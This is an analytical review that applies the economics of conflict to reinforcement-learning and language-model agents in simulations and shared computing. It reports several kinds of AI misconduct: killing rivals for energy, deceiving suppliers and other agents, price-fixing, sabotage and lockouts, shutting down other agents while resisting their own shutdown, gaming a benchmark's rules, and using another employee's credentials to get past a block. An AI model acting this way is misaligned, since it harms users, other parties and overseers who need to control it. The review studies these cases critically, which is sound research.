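In the fifth run, two agents shared one patch of fruit, which left one of them without a trading partner. An agent with plenty of greens learned to drop some for the agent without a partner, then traded with the other while the greens were being collected. When the researchers stopped it from dropping greens, the agent without a partner stood in the way of the trade and tried to grab the food. Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, an anthropological term for letting others take food because it isn't worth defending. The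 behaviour also appeared in three of ten later runs in which one food was more plentiful than the other.

In the bargaining models' terms, the gift is a settlement. Garbus and Pollack estimate that an agent loses about half a point when it gives up half a unit of food and gains about 4.5 points from a successful swap, so it loses little by giving food to an agent that could spoil the swap. The payoffs also favoured sharing, because an agent that seized all of one food would still earn only 0.1 points per step without the other. But the agents had no attack action, so the study doesn't test whether they would choose settlement over violence.

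The agents seem to have needed repeated meetings to learn to trade. When there was no penalty for staying out at night, they rarely gathered at the campfire, and they sometimes gave away spare food but did not learn to trade it, even after ten days of training. The agents' neural networks had a memory layer, which let them respond to what others had done earlier. When the researchers kept an agent's usual partner away, the agent sometimes traded normally with another and sometimes did not trade at all.

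### Farming among cheaters

Property can also fail without violence. In *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents*, the most rewarding plant grows poorly unless an agent waters it and removes a competing weed. Any agent can harvest it, including those that did no work. A less rewarding wild plant grows without tending.

Four agents learned to farm only when wild food was scarce and their discount factor (γ) was high. In the successful example, γ was 0.999. A full cycle of summer and winter takes 40 steps, so an agent with this γ values a harvest one cycle away at 96% of an immediate one. With a γ of 0.95, it would value that harvest at only 13%, too little to justify much work. Once they had learned to farm, the agents continued even when the researchers made wild food plentiful again.

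With more than about five agents, farming did not emerge, because some agents ate the crops and left the work to others. When the researchers let agents keep their positions from one episode to the next, the limit rose to about ten. If everyone harvests equally, an agent in a group of n gets only 1/n of what its work adds, which may explain why group size matters. An agent that gives up 1 unit to work gains only if the work adds more than 4 units to the harvest in a group of four, or more than 10 in a group of ten. In the guns-and-butter model, a larger group weakens the incentive to produce in the same way.

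The researchers then let agents reproduce. An agent whose total reward passed a threshold gained a copy that started with the same policy, and agents that earned too little died. Farming now survived as the population grew to 32, the most the simulation allowed. The researchers call this social learning a "firewall" against cheaters, although the program copied successful agents whether they farmed or cheated.

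This is closer to natural selection than to learning from others, because the copies inherit a whole policy instead of watching others farm. It may protect production because a cheater whose copies replace the farmers around it soon has nothing to eat, whereas a farmer's copies add to the harvest. The agents had no attack action, so the experiment can't show whether farmers would have defended their crops by force or whether hungry agents would have raided them.

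Patience supported production here, but it led to more attacks in Gathering and leads to war in the two-period model. Its effect depends on which delayed reward an agent can obtain, such as a crop, a partner's next offer or time alone with the food. A high discount factor makes all of these more valuable, so it doesn't by itself make a learner peaceful or aggressive.

### Do models without settlement overpredict fighting?

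An experimenter who uses the level of arming in the guns-and-butter model to predict how often agents attack may badly overpredict fighting, because agents that settle may arm heavily and never attack. The model's error in predicting arming is smaller, and it disappears if the agents divide the goods according to their chances of winning. Giving agents the option to settle doesn't guarantee peace, though. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, over a third of players chose to fight where the theory predicted sharing.

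A learner can settle only if it has something to offer and can tell whether the other side has kept the deal. Gathering's agents can't hand over apples, so all they can offer is not to fire. The farmers in the agriculture study eat what they harvest on the spot, so they have no store to share or withhold. The learners that Rachum and colleagues trained on Chicken could recognise one another, which was enough for stable pecking orders but not for trade. Garbus and Pollack's agents are the best equipped of these to settle, since they can put food down as an offer, take it back and remember who cheated. Agents that use language can also negotiate, but a promise binds them only if breaking it leaves them worse off.

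Sometimes, too, no settlement would benefit both agents. In the earlier exclusion example, where one unit of food regrows per step, a single agent can gather everything. If one agent attacks while its rival continues to gather, the attacker gains 10 units and the rival loses 10. The attack wastes no food, so no transfer could leave both better off than fighting.

If 1.5 units of food regrow per step, an agent working alone cannot gather it all. An attacker then gains only 2.5 units while its rival loses 17.5, so both would benefit if the rival handed over any amount between those two in exchange for not being attacked. An experimenter could add a way to hand over food and compare regrowth rates of 1.5 and 1 unit per step. Learners capable of settling should make this trade at the higher rate but have little reason to at the lower one, unless both would otherwise waste time attacking each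 other.

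## Language-model agents in simulated societies

Unlike a reinforcement learner, which has to discover by trial and error what it gains from an attack, a language model starts a simulation with a great deal of information about fighting. Its developers first trained it to predict text written by people, including war histories, survival stories and economics papers, and then to follow instructions and avoid some kinds of harm. To turn it into an agent, a researcher writes a prompt that describes a world and lists the possible actions. The model responds with text that names an action, and a program carries it out.

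In the simulations below, the language model itself never changes. When an agent loses a fight, the program adds a note about the defeat to a text memory, which goes into later prompts. A reinforcement learner would instead lower its estimate of what fighting is worth. The language-model agent also receives no numerical reward and has no discount factor. If the prompt sets no goal either, the agent has no payoff in the economic sense, and an economic model of conflict can predict its behaviour only if someone assumes a goal, such as staying alive.

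Language models may also respond to what a situation resembles. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that their play in repeated games varies with the framing even when the strategic structure, and therefore the equilibrium, stays the same. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that language models tended to cooperate instead of converging to equilibrium in two standard games, one about sharing a network and one about competing firms. Most models could play the best response when the prompt told them to, but that instruction leaves the agent little strategic thinking to do.

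The most direct test would put language models into contests economists have already solved. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) looked for published comparisons of language models and people in Tullock contests and found none. Most of the evidence comes from more complex simulated societies, where it is harder to work out what a self-interested agent should do.

### Killing for energy

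In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami adapted Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents compete for food on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stays put. It gains 50 units from each energy source it reaches and dies when its energy runs out. It can give energy to a neighbour, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt contained these rules but no goal.

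To test extreme scarcity, the researchers placed two agents side by side with 20 units each and no energy sources. They tried eight models, first with the standard prompt and then with one added sentence, which told the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. The paper reports percentages, but its averages and spreads imply six trials per model for each prompt:

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with an attack, "game" prompt | Trials with sharing |
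|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The last column is for the standard prompt.)

Masumori and Ikegami report attack rates above 80% "in the strongest models", but only GPT-4o reached that level. They also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, although GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which they count among the larger ones, never attacked.

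If each agent wants to live as long as possible, the conflict models clearly predict that both should attack at once, before the other does. An agent that stays put has about 20 steps to live, and killing its neighbour could add up to 20 more. The prompt mentions no drawback to attacking and no chance of failure. With no food to gather, an attacker also gives up no production, so the opportunity-cost effect is as strong as it can be. GPT-4o came close to this prediction, but five of the eight models did the opposite. Either those five ignored their incentives or survival was not their goal, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

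A second experiment suggests that even the aggressive models did not consistently try to survive. The researchers told agents to fetch a treasure beyond lethal poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had killed its neighbour in half the trials, walked into the poison every time. GPT-4o obeyed in only a third of the trials, which is consistent with self-preservation.

The study provides less evidence about how attacks change with scarcity. In longer runs with plenty of energy and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally. But those runs also differed from the two-agent test in crowding and in whether agents could reproduce, and the researchers did not measure attack rates at intermediate amounts of available energy. An experimenter could isolate the effect of scarcity by keeping the two agents and adding energy sources one at a time.

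### From robbery to a ruler

Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that people without a government would be at war with one another, and would submit to a sovereign in exchange for security. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to reproduce this with language models. It used GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to run nine agents that each started with 10 units of land and 2 of food.

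Each day, an agent eats one unit of food and can farm, rob, trade or donate. Farming yields a random amount of food between zero and the number of units of land the agent holds, so an agent with 10 units of land grows 5 units of food on average. The victim of a robbery can resist or concede. If the victim resists, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two agents' strengths, as in Hirshleifer's difference form, but those strengths are fixed rather than chosen through arming. If the victim concedes, it permanently becomes the robber's subordinate, and the robber is supposed to protect it.

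In all four baseline runs, every agent eventually came under one ruler, in one case on day 21. Dai and colleagues then compared behaviour before and after this point across 85 runs, most of which varied the agents or the settings:

| Share of all actions | Before a single ruler | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robbery that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
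| Trade offers | 13.2% | 22.8% |

The researchers see this as support for Hobbes, but the result follows largely from their rules. Agents can't leave a ruler, and when a ruler concedes to another agent, all its subordinates go with it. Groups can therefore merge but never split, and eight concessions are enough to unite nine agents. Subordinates also have to accept whatever their ruler takes, so resistance had to fall once everyone had the same ruler.

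Scarcity can't explain the early robberies either. An agent with its original land grew five times as much food as it needed on an average day, and fell short of one unit only 10% of the time. On the first day, a rival's whole food store held less than half an average harvest. Stealing land could benefit an agent later, but the prompt is a simpler explanation. Dai and colleagues told the agents that they were self-centred and unrestrained by ethics, that successful robbery would raise their social position and farming would not, and that an agent with less than one unit of food would rob next.

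The agents' concessions also matched the prompt more closely than their actual chances of winning. An agent whose strength was one standard deviation above its opponent's won only 55% of fights, so most losers had a good chance next time. But the researchers told victims in the prompt that an agent that kept losing was unlikely to win, and that conceding made sense only after many defeats by the same robber. The agents needed their memories to follow this advice, and when the researchers cut the memory from 30 events to one, agents took over 90 days on average to unite.

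*Artificial Leviathan* didn't vary how effective fighting was. Liu and Xiong (2026), in *MASS*, did so in a similar story about the origin of the state. MASS is a system that writes social science papers and runs its own simulations to get data for them. In this case, it simulated up to 200 agents in a world without a state, and effectiveness (m) rose as they passed through Stone, Bronze and Iron stages. Liu and Xiong compared the results with a 2024 theory by the economist Zhongyuan Han:

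| | Theory | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders first emerge | m = 0.76 | m = 0.86 |
| Leaders become stable | m near 1.0 | m above 0.97 |
| Resources spent on conflict without leaders | 30–45% | about 23% |
| Resources spent on conflict with leaders | below 10% | below 10% |

These results match the theory only in part, although Liu and Xiong say that they align with it. Leaders become stable at about the predicted point but first emerge somewhat late, so the change from no leaders to stable ones takes up less than half the predicted range of m. Conflict spending without leaders is about a quarter below the lower end of its predicted range. For comparison, two agents in the basic guns-and-butter model would spend 23% on arms when m is about 0.3, and 46% when m is 0.86. Conflict spending in the simulation fell once leaders emerged, as the theory predicts, but the amount did not match.

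Even the direction is weak evidence, because m and time rose together. Leaders might have emerged because the agents had been interacting for longer. One of the simulation's rules also makes agents less willing to fight after a failed interaction, which could lower conflict spending without any leaders. Liu and Xiong could separate these explanations by running the whole simulation several times with m fixed at 0.5 and several times with m fixed at 1.2.

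The agents also weren't free to disagree with the theory. MASS draws up a plan of action for its research topic, here the proposition that conflict is necessary for state formation, and the prompt instructs every agent to follow the plan. One agent's recorded decision was to "cap conflict spending at 74 units (8.8%)" because this would advance hierarchy. One would expect that reasoning from a model writing up the theory much more than from a model simulating a Bronze Age farmer. Another rule appears to forbid anyone from imposing government except by violence, which would make conflict necessary for a state by construction.

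### Five populations under the same rules

In *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the company Emergence AI tested different language models under the same rules. Ten agents live in a simulated town for 15 days. Their energy runs down constantly, and they die if it reaches zero. Recharging takes credits. Each agent starts with three and earns more mainly by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also steal up to ten credits from someone nearby, punch people or set buildings on fire, although the rules forbid all three.

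Four towns each ran on a single model and a fifth had a mixture of all four. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's online account, gives the crime counts below. The last column comes from the paper and counts claims of having no credits that the town's records proved false:

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | False claims of having no credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 3 |
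| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |

In the economists' models, these five towns would be identical, since their endowments, rules and payoffs were the same. The models could describe at most some of the populations, and the differences would have to be explained by capability or goals, both hard to measure here. The GPT-5 mini agents committed almost no crime, but they died within a week because they failed to do what was needed to survive, so their low crime count is not evidence that they had found a peaceful equilibrium.

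The crime counts are also a poor measure of appropriation. Akkil and colleagues' breakdown for the mixed town lists 158 acts of violence, 55 fires and only 24 thefts, so about nine in ten crimes took nothing. (These add up to 237, not 352, and the company doesn't explain the difference.) In the Claude town, agents begged for credits while hiding the ones they had. This is appropriation by deceit, which a count of attacks doesn't include. The 18 cases probably came from a handful of episodes, because the same lie told to five agents counted as five cases.

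Emergence AI puts most weight on its finding about Claude agents. They committed no crimes in their own town, but one of the two in the mixed town threatened another agent and stole from it twice. The company says this shows that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. Retaliation seems a better explanation, because the target of all three acts was Flora, an agent that had burned down the Claude agent's home twice. If the Claude agent had picked up a general habit of crime, we would expect it to have robbed someone else as well during its more than 4,000 actions. The other Claude agent in the mixed town committed no crimes.

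The Grok agents changed more, with crimes falling from 4.6% of their actions in the Grok town to 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that more peaceful neighbours restrained them. But the mixed town had only three Grok agents, in three of the ten roles, and the roles had very different instructions. A fair comparison would use the same three roles in both towns, or rotate the models through all ten.

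The company acknowledges most of the other limits. The figures describe one representative run of each town, though the company says repeated runs went broadly the same way. It chose cheaper models instead of each developer's best, and it makes no causal claims about them.

### Does the prompt suggest conflict?

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a critique of such simulations, uses the term "goal injection" for prompts that instruct agents to show the behaviour under study. *Artificial Leviathan* and MASS both used such prompts, so their agents' robberies and hierarchies are weak evidence of how language models behave without those instructions.

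Emergence World's prompt describes violence as criminal, but also lists punching as one way to restore "influence", a need that each agent has to maintain. It reserves arson for characters driven to "destruction, revenge, or chaos", which reads like an invitation to play such a character. One role's job is to manufacture "productive conflict", partly through physical confrontation. Yet in the mixed town, the agent with that role committed only three crimes, while two other agents running on the same model, Gemini, committed 216 between them. In the Claude town, agents given the same prompts committed no crimes. The wording may have made violence more likely, but models evidently differ a great deal in how they respond to it.

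The Sugarscape prompt gives the least encouragement to attack, though it does mention that an agent can "attack and kill" others for their energy. Masumori and Ikegami tried milder wording in preliminary trials and saw similar behaviour. The sentence about a game seemed to have a larger effect, with GPT-4o's attacks falling from five to one. The researchers take this as a sign that its earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct, but it could equally mean that GPT-4o was responding to the kind of scene the prompt described. With so few trials, the drop could also be luck. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up about 8% of the time, and comparing eight models gave it more chances to appear.

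A better control would vary the wording and the payoffs separately. In the earlier raiding example, attacking is worthwhile only if the loot exceeds 14 units. An experimenter could offer some agents 10 units and others 18, and describe the attack to half of each group as a raid and to the other half as "option B". Agents that follow their payoffs should attack at 18 and not at 10, whatever the label. If the label matters more, attack rates will differ between the two descriptions even when the loot is the same. The prompt should state what counts as success, such as the amount of food at the end, without advising agents how to achieve it. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) gives no such advice in a simulated world where agents can attack and survival pressure varies.

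The result should also hold for different models and different wordings of the same instructions. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) recommends this approach because a pattern in a simulation doesn't show what caused it. Few studies follow it, according to *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026). *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) comes closer. Its agents choose between attack and restraint under several conditions, and the researchers checked whether their main findings depended on any single model. Letting the agents communicate reduced conflict by 22.5 percentage points. The direction of this effect fits the bargaining models, in which talking can help agents coordinate on peace.

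### Are the agents imitating stories?

Before one attack in the Sugarscape study, an agent sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." This sounds like science fiction, and may partly reflect science fiction in the model's training text. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) raises the same doubt about the conventions that emerge among language models, which might reflect real social dynamics or just regularities in the training text.

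Masumori and Ikegami would accept much of this. They argue that models absorb survival reasoning from human writing. For someone deciding whether to let such agents share a resource, an attack does the same damage wherever the idea came from. Imitation is a more serious problem for testing the economics. A model trained on text about Hobbes or the guns-and-butter model may reproduce the theory's result without responding to any incentive, in which case the result is not evidence for the theory. An agent that attacks because a scene resembles a famine story may also behave differently when the same payoffs appear in an office setting.

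Researchers can partly check for this by asking the model, in a separate conversation, which theory the experiment is about. They can also use numbers that don't appear in any textbook, or run other kinds of agents in the same world. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compares language models with agents that follow fixed rules, and concludes that the simple agents help to interpret the language models' behaviour. Reinforcement learners would be an even better comparison, because they aren't trained on human writing.

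The most informative control would be a world in which imitating familiar stories and responding to payoffs lead to different behavior. The example of the walled gardens and the shared pond is such a world. Poorer soil and fewer fish both resemble the start of a story in which hungry people turn on each other, so agents that imitate famine stories should fight more in both cases. The contested-pool formula predicts more fighting when the soil is poor but less when the fish are few. If agents follow that pattern, they are probably responding to the payoffs.

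## Agents that share compute, money and other resources

Companies now run AI agents on shared computers, accounts and budgets. Each agent has its own task, but it may be able to slow or stop the others. To apply the economics of conflict to these agents, we need to know what they produce, what they can take from one another, what they give up to attack and who prevents attacks.

### Fitting the model to deployed agents

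On a shared computer system, an agent's resource (R) is its processing time and the number of requests it may send to outside services. It produces by completing the tasks its user sets. Appropriation includes shutting down another agent's programs, locking it out of a machine and defending against such attacks. In a market, agents produce by buying and selling goods, and can take money from suppliers, rivals or customers by deceiving them.

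| In the models | On a shared computer system | In a market |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Completed tasks | Goods bought and sold |
| What agents can take | Processing time, request limits, control of files | Customers, money |
| Cost of an attack | A few commands, plus any penalty | Lost sales, plus any penalty |
| Who enforces property | The operator of the system | The market's operator, courts |

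Attacking a computer system can require few resources. Suppose four agents equally share an account that allows 100 requests a minute, so each gets 25 but could use up to 40. An agent that shuts down one rival raises its own share to about 33, which gives it 500 extra requests over the next hour. If the attempt takes a minute, the attacker gives up 25 requests, so by the attack threshold the attempt is worthwhile even with a 10% chance of success. If the account allowed 160 requests a minute, every agent would already have all it could use, and an attacker would gain nothing. Scarcity should therefore matter here for the same reason as in Gathering.

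Enforcement is the largest difference from the economists' models, which usually assume that only owners protect their property. The operator of a computer system can often make an attack impossible, whereas a government can usually only punish theft afterwards. The models should therefore apply to resources that the operator leaves open to seizure, on purpose or by mistake.

The predictions below assume that a language-model agent values only finishing its task.

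### Congestion without attack

Agents can harm one another without attacking, simply by overusing a shared resource. This is called congestion. If seven electric cars all drive to two charging points, most of them waste the trip, although no driver meant to obstruct the others. An attacker gains by stopping a rival, while a driver in a queue would be just as happy if the rival had charged somewhere else.

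In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, the physicist Neil Johnson studied congestion on its own. Seven agents repeatedly chose whether to request a resource that could serve between one and six of them. They didn't know its capacity. Each used a small language model to forecast demand from the number of requests in recent rounds. If the requests were within capacity, agents that had made one gained a point and the others lost a point. If the requests exceeded capacity, the scores were reversed.

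Johnson compared five populations. In the simplest, each agent in effect flipped its own weighted coin to decide whether to ask. The others used combinations of different language models, a basic form of reinforcement learning and a tendency to group with agents that behaved alike.

The best population depended on the share of agents the resource could serve. When that share was less than about half, the coin-flippers overloaded the resource least, and model diversity and reinforcement learning made overload worse. The ranking reversed above that point in groups of 7, 11 and 15 agents. Populations with both diverse models and learning almost never overloaded a resource that could serve more than 60% of their agents.

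Johnson attributes this to the size of the groups that act together. The diverse learners usually split into two opposing groups of three and a lone agent, so when one group asked for access, the other tended to hold back. Three requests fit a resource with four places but overload one with two. Identical learners could do worse under scarcity, because all seven might ask at once. Deliberate grouping helped when places were scarce and hurt when they were plentiful. With 15 agents, it cut overload by about 12 percentage points at a ratio of 0.40 and raised it by about 9 at 0.67.

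The paper's title attributes the problem to intelligence, but the simple, coin-flipping agents were also given the right rate of requests. Johnson set each one's chance of asking to the resource's capacity divided by the number of agents, so with two places for seven agents, each asked two-sevenths of the time. Basic probability then gives an overload in 32% of rounds with two places and 26% with one. The most elaborate population overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds with one place. Much of that gap may come from the simple agents' request rate, which a designer could also give to intelligent agents.

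Johnson also reports that some agents did well while the system failed. When the resource had room for only one agent, agents that tended to follow their model's forecast won 84% of rounds. But the resource was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, so they must have won mostly by holding back. A high score therefore doesn't mean that an agent got to use the resource.

Johnson recommends that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations give every car identical, cheap software. This works only if the cars make their choices independently. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that copies of a language model often don't choose independently. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same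 moment, which sharply reduced their rewards. Identical cars might therefore drive to the chargers at the same time unless their software includes a random delay.

### A queue that becomes a contest

Anthropic also had agents manage queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. Agents with no other way to coordinate wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

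This is congestion, since no agent attacked another, but it can also have the structure of a Tullock contest. Suppose that an agent's share of the accepted jobs equals its share of the requests. Requests then work like arming with an effectiveness (m) of 1. If n agents compete for Z jobs and each request costs c, measured in jobs, the contested-pool formula gives

total requests = (n − 1)Z / (nc)

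With ten agents and 117 jobs, 2.4 million requests would be the equilibrium if the cost of a request, c, were about 1/23,000 of the value of a job. That is plausible for a request that a program sends automatically. But Anthropic doesn't report c or the number of agents. The run doesn't test the formula, because any number of requests would fit it for some value of c.

A new experiment could test the formula. If the operator charged 1% of a job's value for each request, the formula predicts about 10,500 requests in total. Doubling the charge should halve that number.

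### Three agents with incompatible tasks

The clearest evidence of attacks comes from another experiment in the same work. Anthropic told three copies of a model to translate the same Python program, each into a different language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Each worked from its own virtual machine, but the program was stored on a fourth, where each copy had enough permissions to lock the others out. The researchers watched for four hours and ran 120 episodes for each model.

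Agents running on every model tested began to fight. They quickly took one another's changes for deliberate obstruction, sabotaged one another's work and defended their own. Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes: force, where one agent locked the others out; passivity, where all but one gave up; truce, where all of them agreed to a resolution; and no settlement.

With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. Agents that made peace often recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They then cleaned up their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in.

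The experiment doesn't test the effects of scarcity. The agents fought because their goals conflicted, not because they were short of computing power. Doubling every machine's capacity would have changed nothing, because the finished program could be in only one of the three languages. In the bargaining models, this is a conflict over a single indivisible good. The experiment therefore doesn't test the direction or size of any effect that the guns-and-butter model predicts.

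A count of outcomes can hide appropriation. Some episodes with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview counted as truces even though one agent had first won by force and then reversed what it had done. The 98% therefore doesn't measure how often agents behaved peacefully. Anthropic remarks that models in this class often locked out their rivals before resolving the conflict, and that greater skill lets an agent use force sooner. Being better at carrying out tasks seems to have made agents better at fighting and, in these models, also better at settling.

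Some truces were bad for the people who had set the tasks. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a tournament in which the programming language with the best performance would win. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two abandoned their users' instructions. Competing over the rules of a test is much less destructive than competing over the code itself, but it still rewards effort spent on winning the prize.

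An operator also can't use the result to estimate how often such fights will occur. Anthropic says behaviour in real use inspired the experiment, but it deliberately made the tasks incompatible. The three agents in each episode were copies of one model, and copies may understand and trust each other more easily than agents from rival companies would.

Agents that share a goal can use common resources without trouble. Anthropic gave 45 agents separate machines, a shared forum and the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 software projects. A team running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, and Anthropic reports no fighting. In the main parts of the code, the team found about as many flaws as agents working separately did with the same amount of computing.

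### A fight among agents that shared limits

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describes an accident that comes closer to the economists' case. Mythos 5 agents were solving mathematics problems, and a fault sometimes started several of them in the same folder, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests to an outside service. Many of the agents shut down others sharing these resources and tried to avoid being shut down themselves.

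Anthropic calls such conflicts very rare and observed only this one. Nobody had told the agents to compete, and an agent that solved one problem didn't stop another from solving a different one. But the request limit created the same kind of incentive as in the earlier example, because each agent could get more when there were fewer agents.

But it's unclear from the card whether the limit was ever tight enough to slow any agent down. The agents may have fought because their shared files kept changing, and some wrote scripts to stop what they took to be duplicate programs. Others apparently didn't know they had rivals. They wrongly concluded that an automatic safeguard was reacting to certain words in their reasoning and stopping them. The conflict models assume that each side knows whom it is fighting, so they don't cover agents like these.

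An experimenter could separate these causes by giving some groups shared files with separate request limits, and other groups separate files with a shared limit. If the second kind of group fights, the experimenter could then raise the limit gradually. According to the exclusion calculation, fighting should stop once every agent has all the requests it can use, so any fighting that continues has a cause other than scarcity.

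### Competing vending machines

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, agents run rival vending machines in the same place for a simulated year. They deal with suppliers and customers, and can email each other. Each agent's instructions are to maximise its profits relative to its competitors', with a warning that only the most profitable will keep operating. An agent therefore benefits when a rival loses money, even if it earns nothing from that loss itself.

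Anthropic reports that when Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, ran against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it was the only one of the three to propose fixing prices. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could control that competitor's prices, and it lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but even after adjusting for this, it colluded at more than twice Opus 4.8's rate.

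Training seems to matter a great deal. Andon Labs had found deception and attempts to gain power in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, a news article on the release, reports that for Opus 4.8 Anthropic left out a part of Opus 4.7's training that covered business skills and resistance to hostile agents, because it had contributed to misbehaviour. The lies, cartels, threats and unpaid refunds then disappeared, according to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation.

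Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception or power-seeking, but says that the model still formed price cartels, though less often than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the next model as a step back towards the earlier ones. By August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Opus 5 had set a record on the single-player version while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds.

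Opus 4.7 and 4.8 may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the missing training caused the whole difference. It is still the best evidence here that changing what a developer trains for changes how agents treat their rivals. It doesn't test the guns-and-butter model, since Andon Labs varied neither the goods at stake nor the cost of competing.

### Guaranteed quotas

According to the contested-pool formula, an operator can reduce fighting by leaving less of the pool open to seizure. If two agents share 100 units of computing, with m and productivity (β) both at 1, each devotes 25 units to arming. If the operator guarantees each agent 40 units, only 20 remain open to seizure, and each devotes 5 to arming. This works only if no agent can break the guarantee.

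Quotas also prevent congestion. In Johnson's game with two places for seven agents, coin-flipping overloads the resource in about a third of rounds, but a rota that assigns the places to two agents each round would never overload it. In the accident with the mathematics problems, separate folders and request limits would have given each agent its own resources instead of shared ones.

Agents sometimes create a kind of property themselves. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours writing an online fantasy game. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files, and most of their changes never reached the finished program, often because the changes clashed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to files it had written. This looks like the expected effect of secure property, but it isn't a controlled test, since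 the models differed in many other ways.

The agents that kept to their own files also worked together very little. Only Sonnet 5 agents managed to share files and still get most of their changes in. A fixed quota has a similar drawback, because it can leave capacity idle. If two agents have 50 requests each and one needs 80 while the other needs 10, they use only 60 of the 100. Letting the busy agent borrow the rest would raise that to 90, but the agents may then compete over who gets to borrow. No quota would have helped the three agents with different target languages, because each user wanted the whole program in a different language.

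### Narrow permissions

Another option is to make attacks fail by denying agents the authority to close each other's accounts or stop each other's programs. An attack would then have almost no chance of success, so under the attack threshold no realistic prize would justify trying. In the language experiment, this would have prevented lockouts but not ended the conflict, because each agent still needed permission to change the program and could have kept overwriting the others' work.

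Tight permissions also stop useful actions. An agent that can't shut down other agents' programs can't stop a faulty one that is using up all the system's resources. Giving this power to a single trusted agent would solve the problem, but the others would depend on how that agent uses it. In the economists' terms, the trusted agent would have a large advantage in fighting, which should reduce arming on both sides without making the division of resources fair.

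Agents may also look for ways around a restriction. Anthropic found Mythos 5 doing so in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored inside the company, or fewer than 100 per million. In a separate test, the model was blocked on a task and used another employee's credentials to get past the block, which it described in its reasoning as "ethically questionable". How reliably a quota limits agents therefore depends on the permissions that protect it.

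### Telling agents about one another

Many of these agents fought without knowing what the others wanted. The language agents mistook interference for hostility, and some of the mathematics agents blamed a safeguard. Telling agents in advance who else is working, and on what, should prevent fights that start from a mistake. The bargaining models support this, since hidden information is one of their main explanations for conflict.

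The evidence for this is indirect. Agents in the language experiment often reached a truce after they worked out one another's goals, but Anthropic ran no version in which they knew those goals from the start. An agent that understands its rival's goal may also attack sooner. Once they knew the facts, the mathematics agents would have had little left to fight about except the request limit, but the language agents would still have wanted different programs.

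Competitors in Vending-Bench Arena knew about each other from the first day, and some used that knowledge to deceive or collude. So knowing about each other is, on its own, more likely to help agents with compatible tasks than agents whose instructions reward a rival's failure.

### Channels for settlement

Agents also need a way to agree. In the language experiment, they did so by leaving notes in the shared files. For the overloaded job queue, Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on common rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

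An agent needs to tell when the other side is lying. Anthropic tested this with a listener that used reports from four sources to make decisions, such as which route to take. One source lied at a fixed rate. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy on the routes, while Sonnet models fell to 62%. An agent could therefore exploit a weaker model by offering it a false truce.

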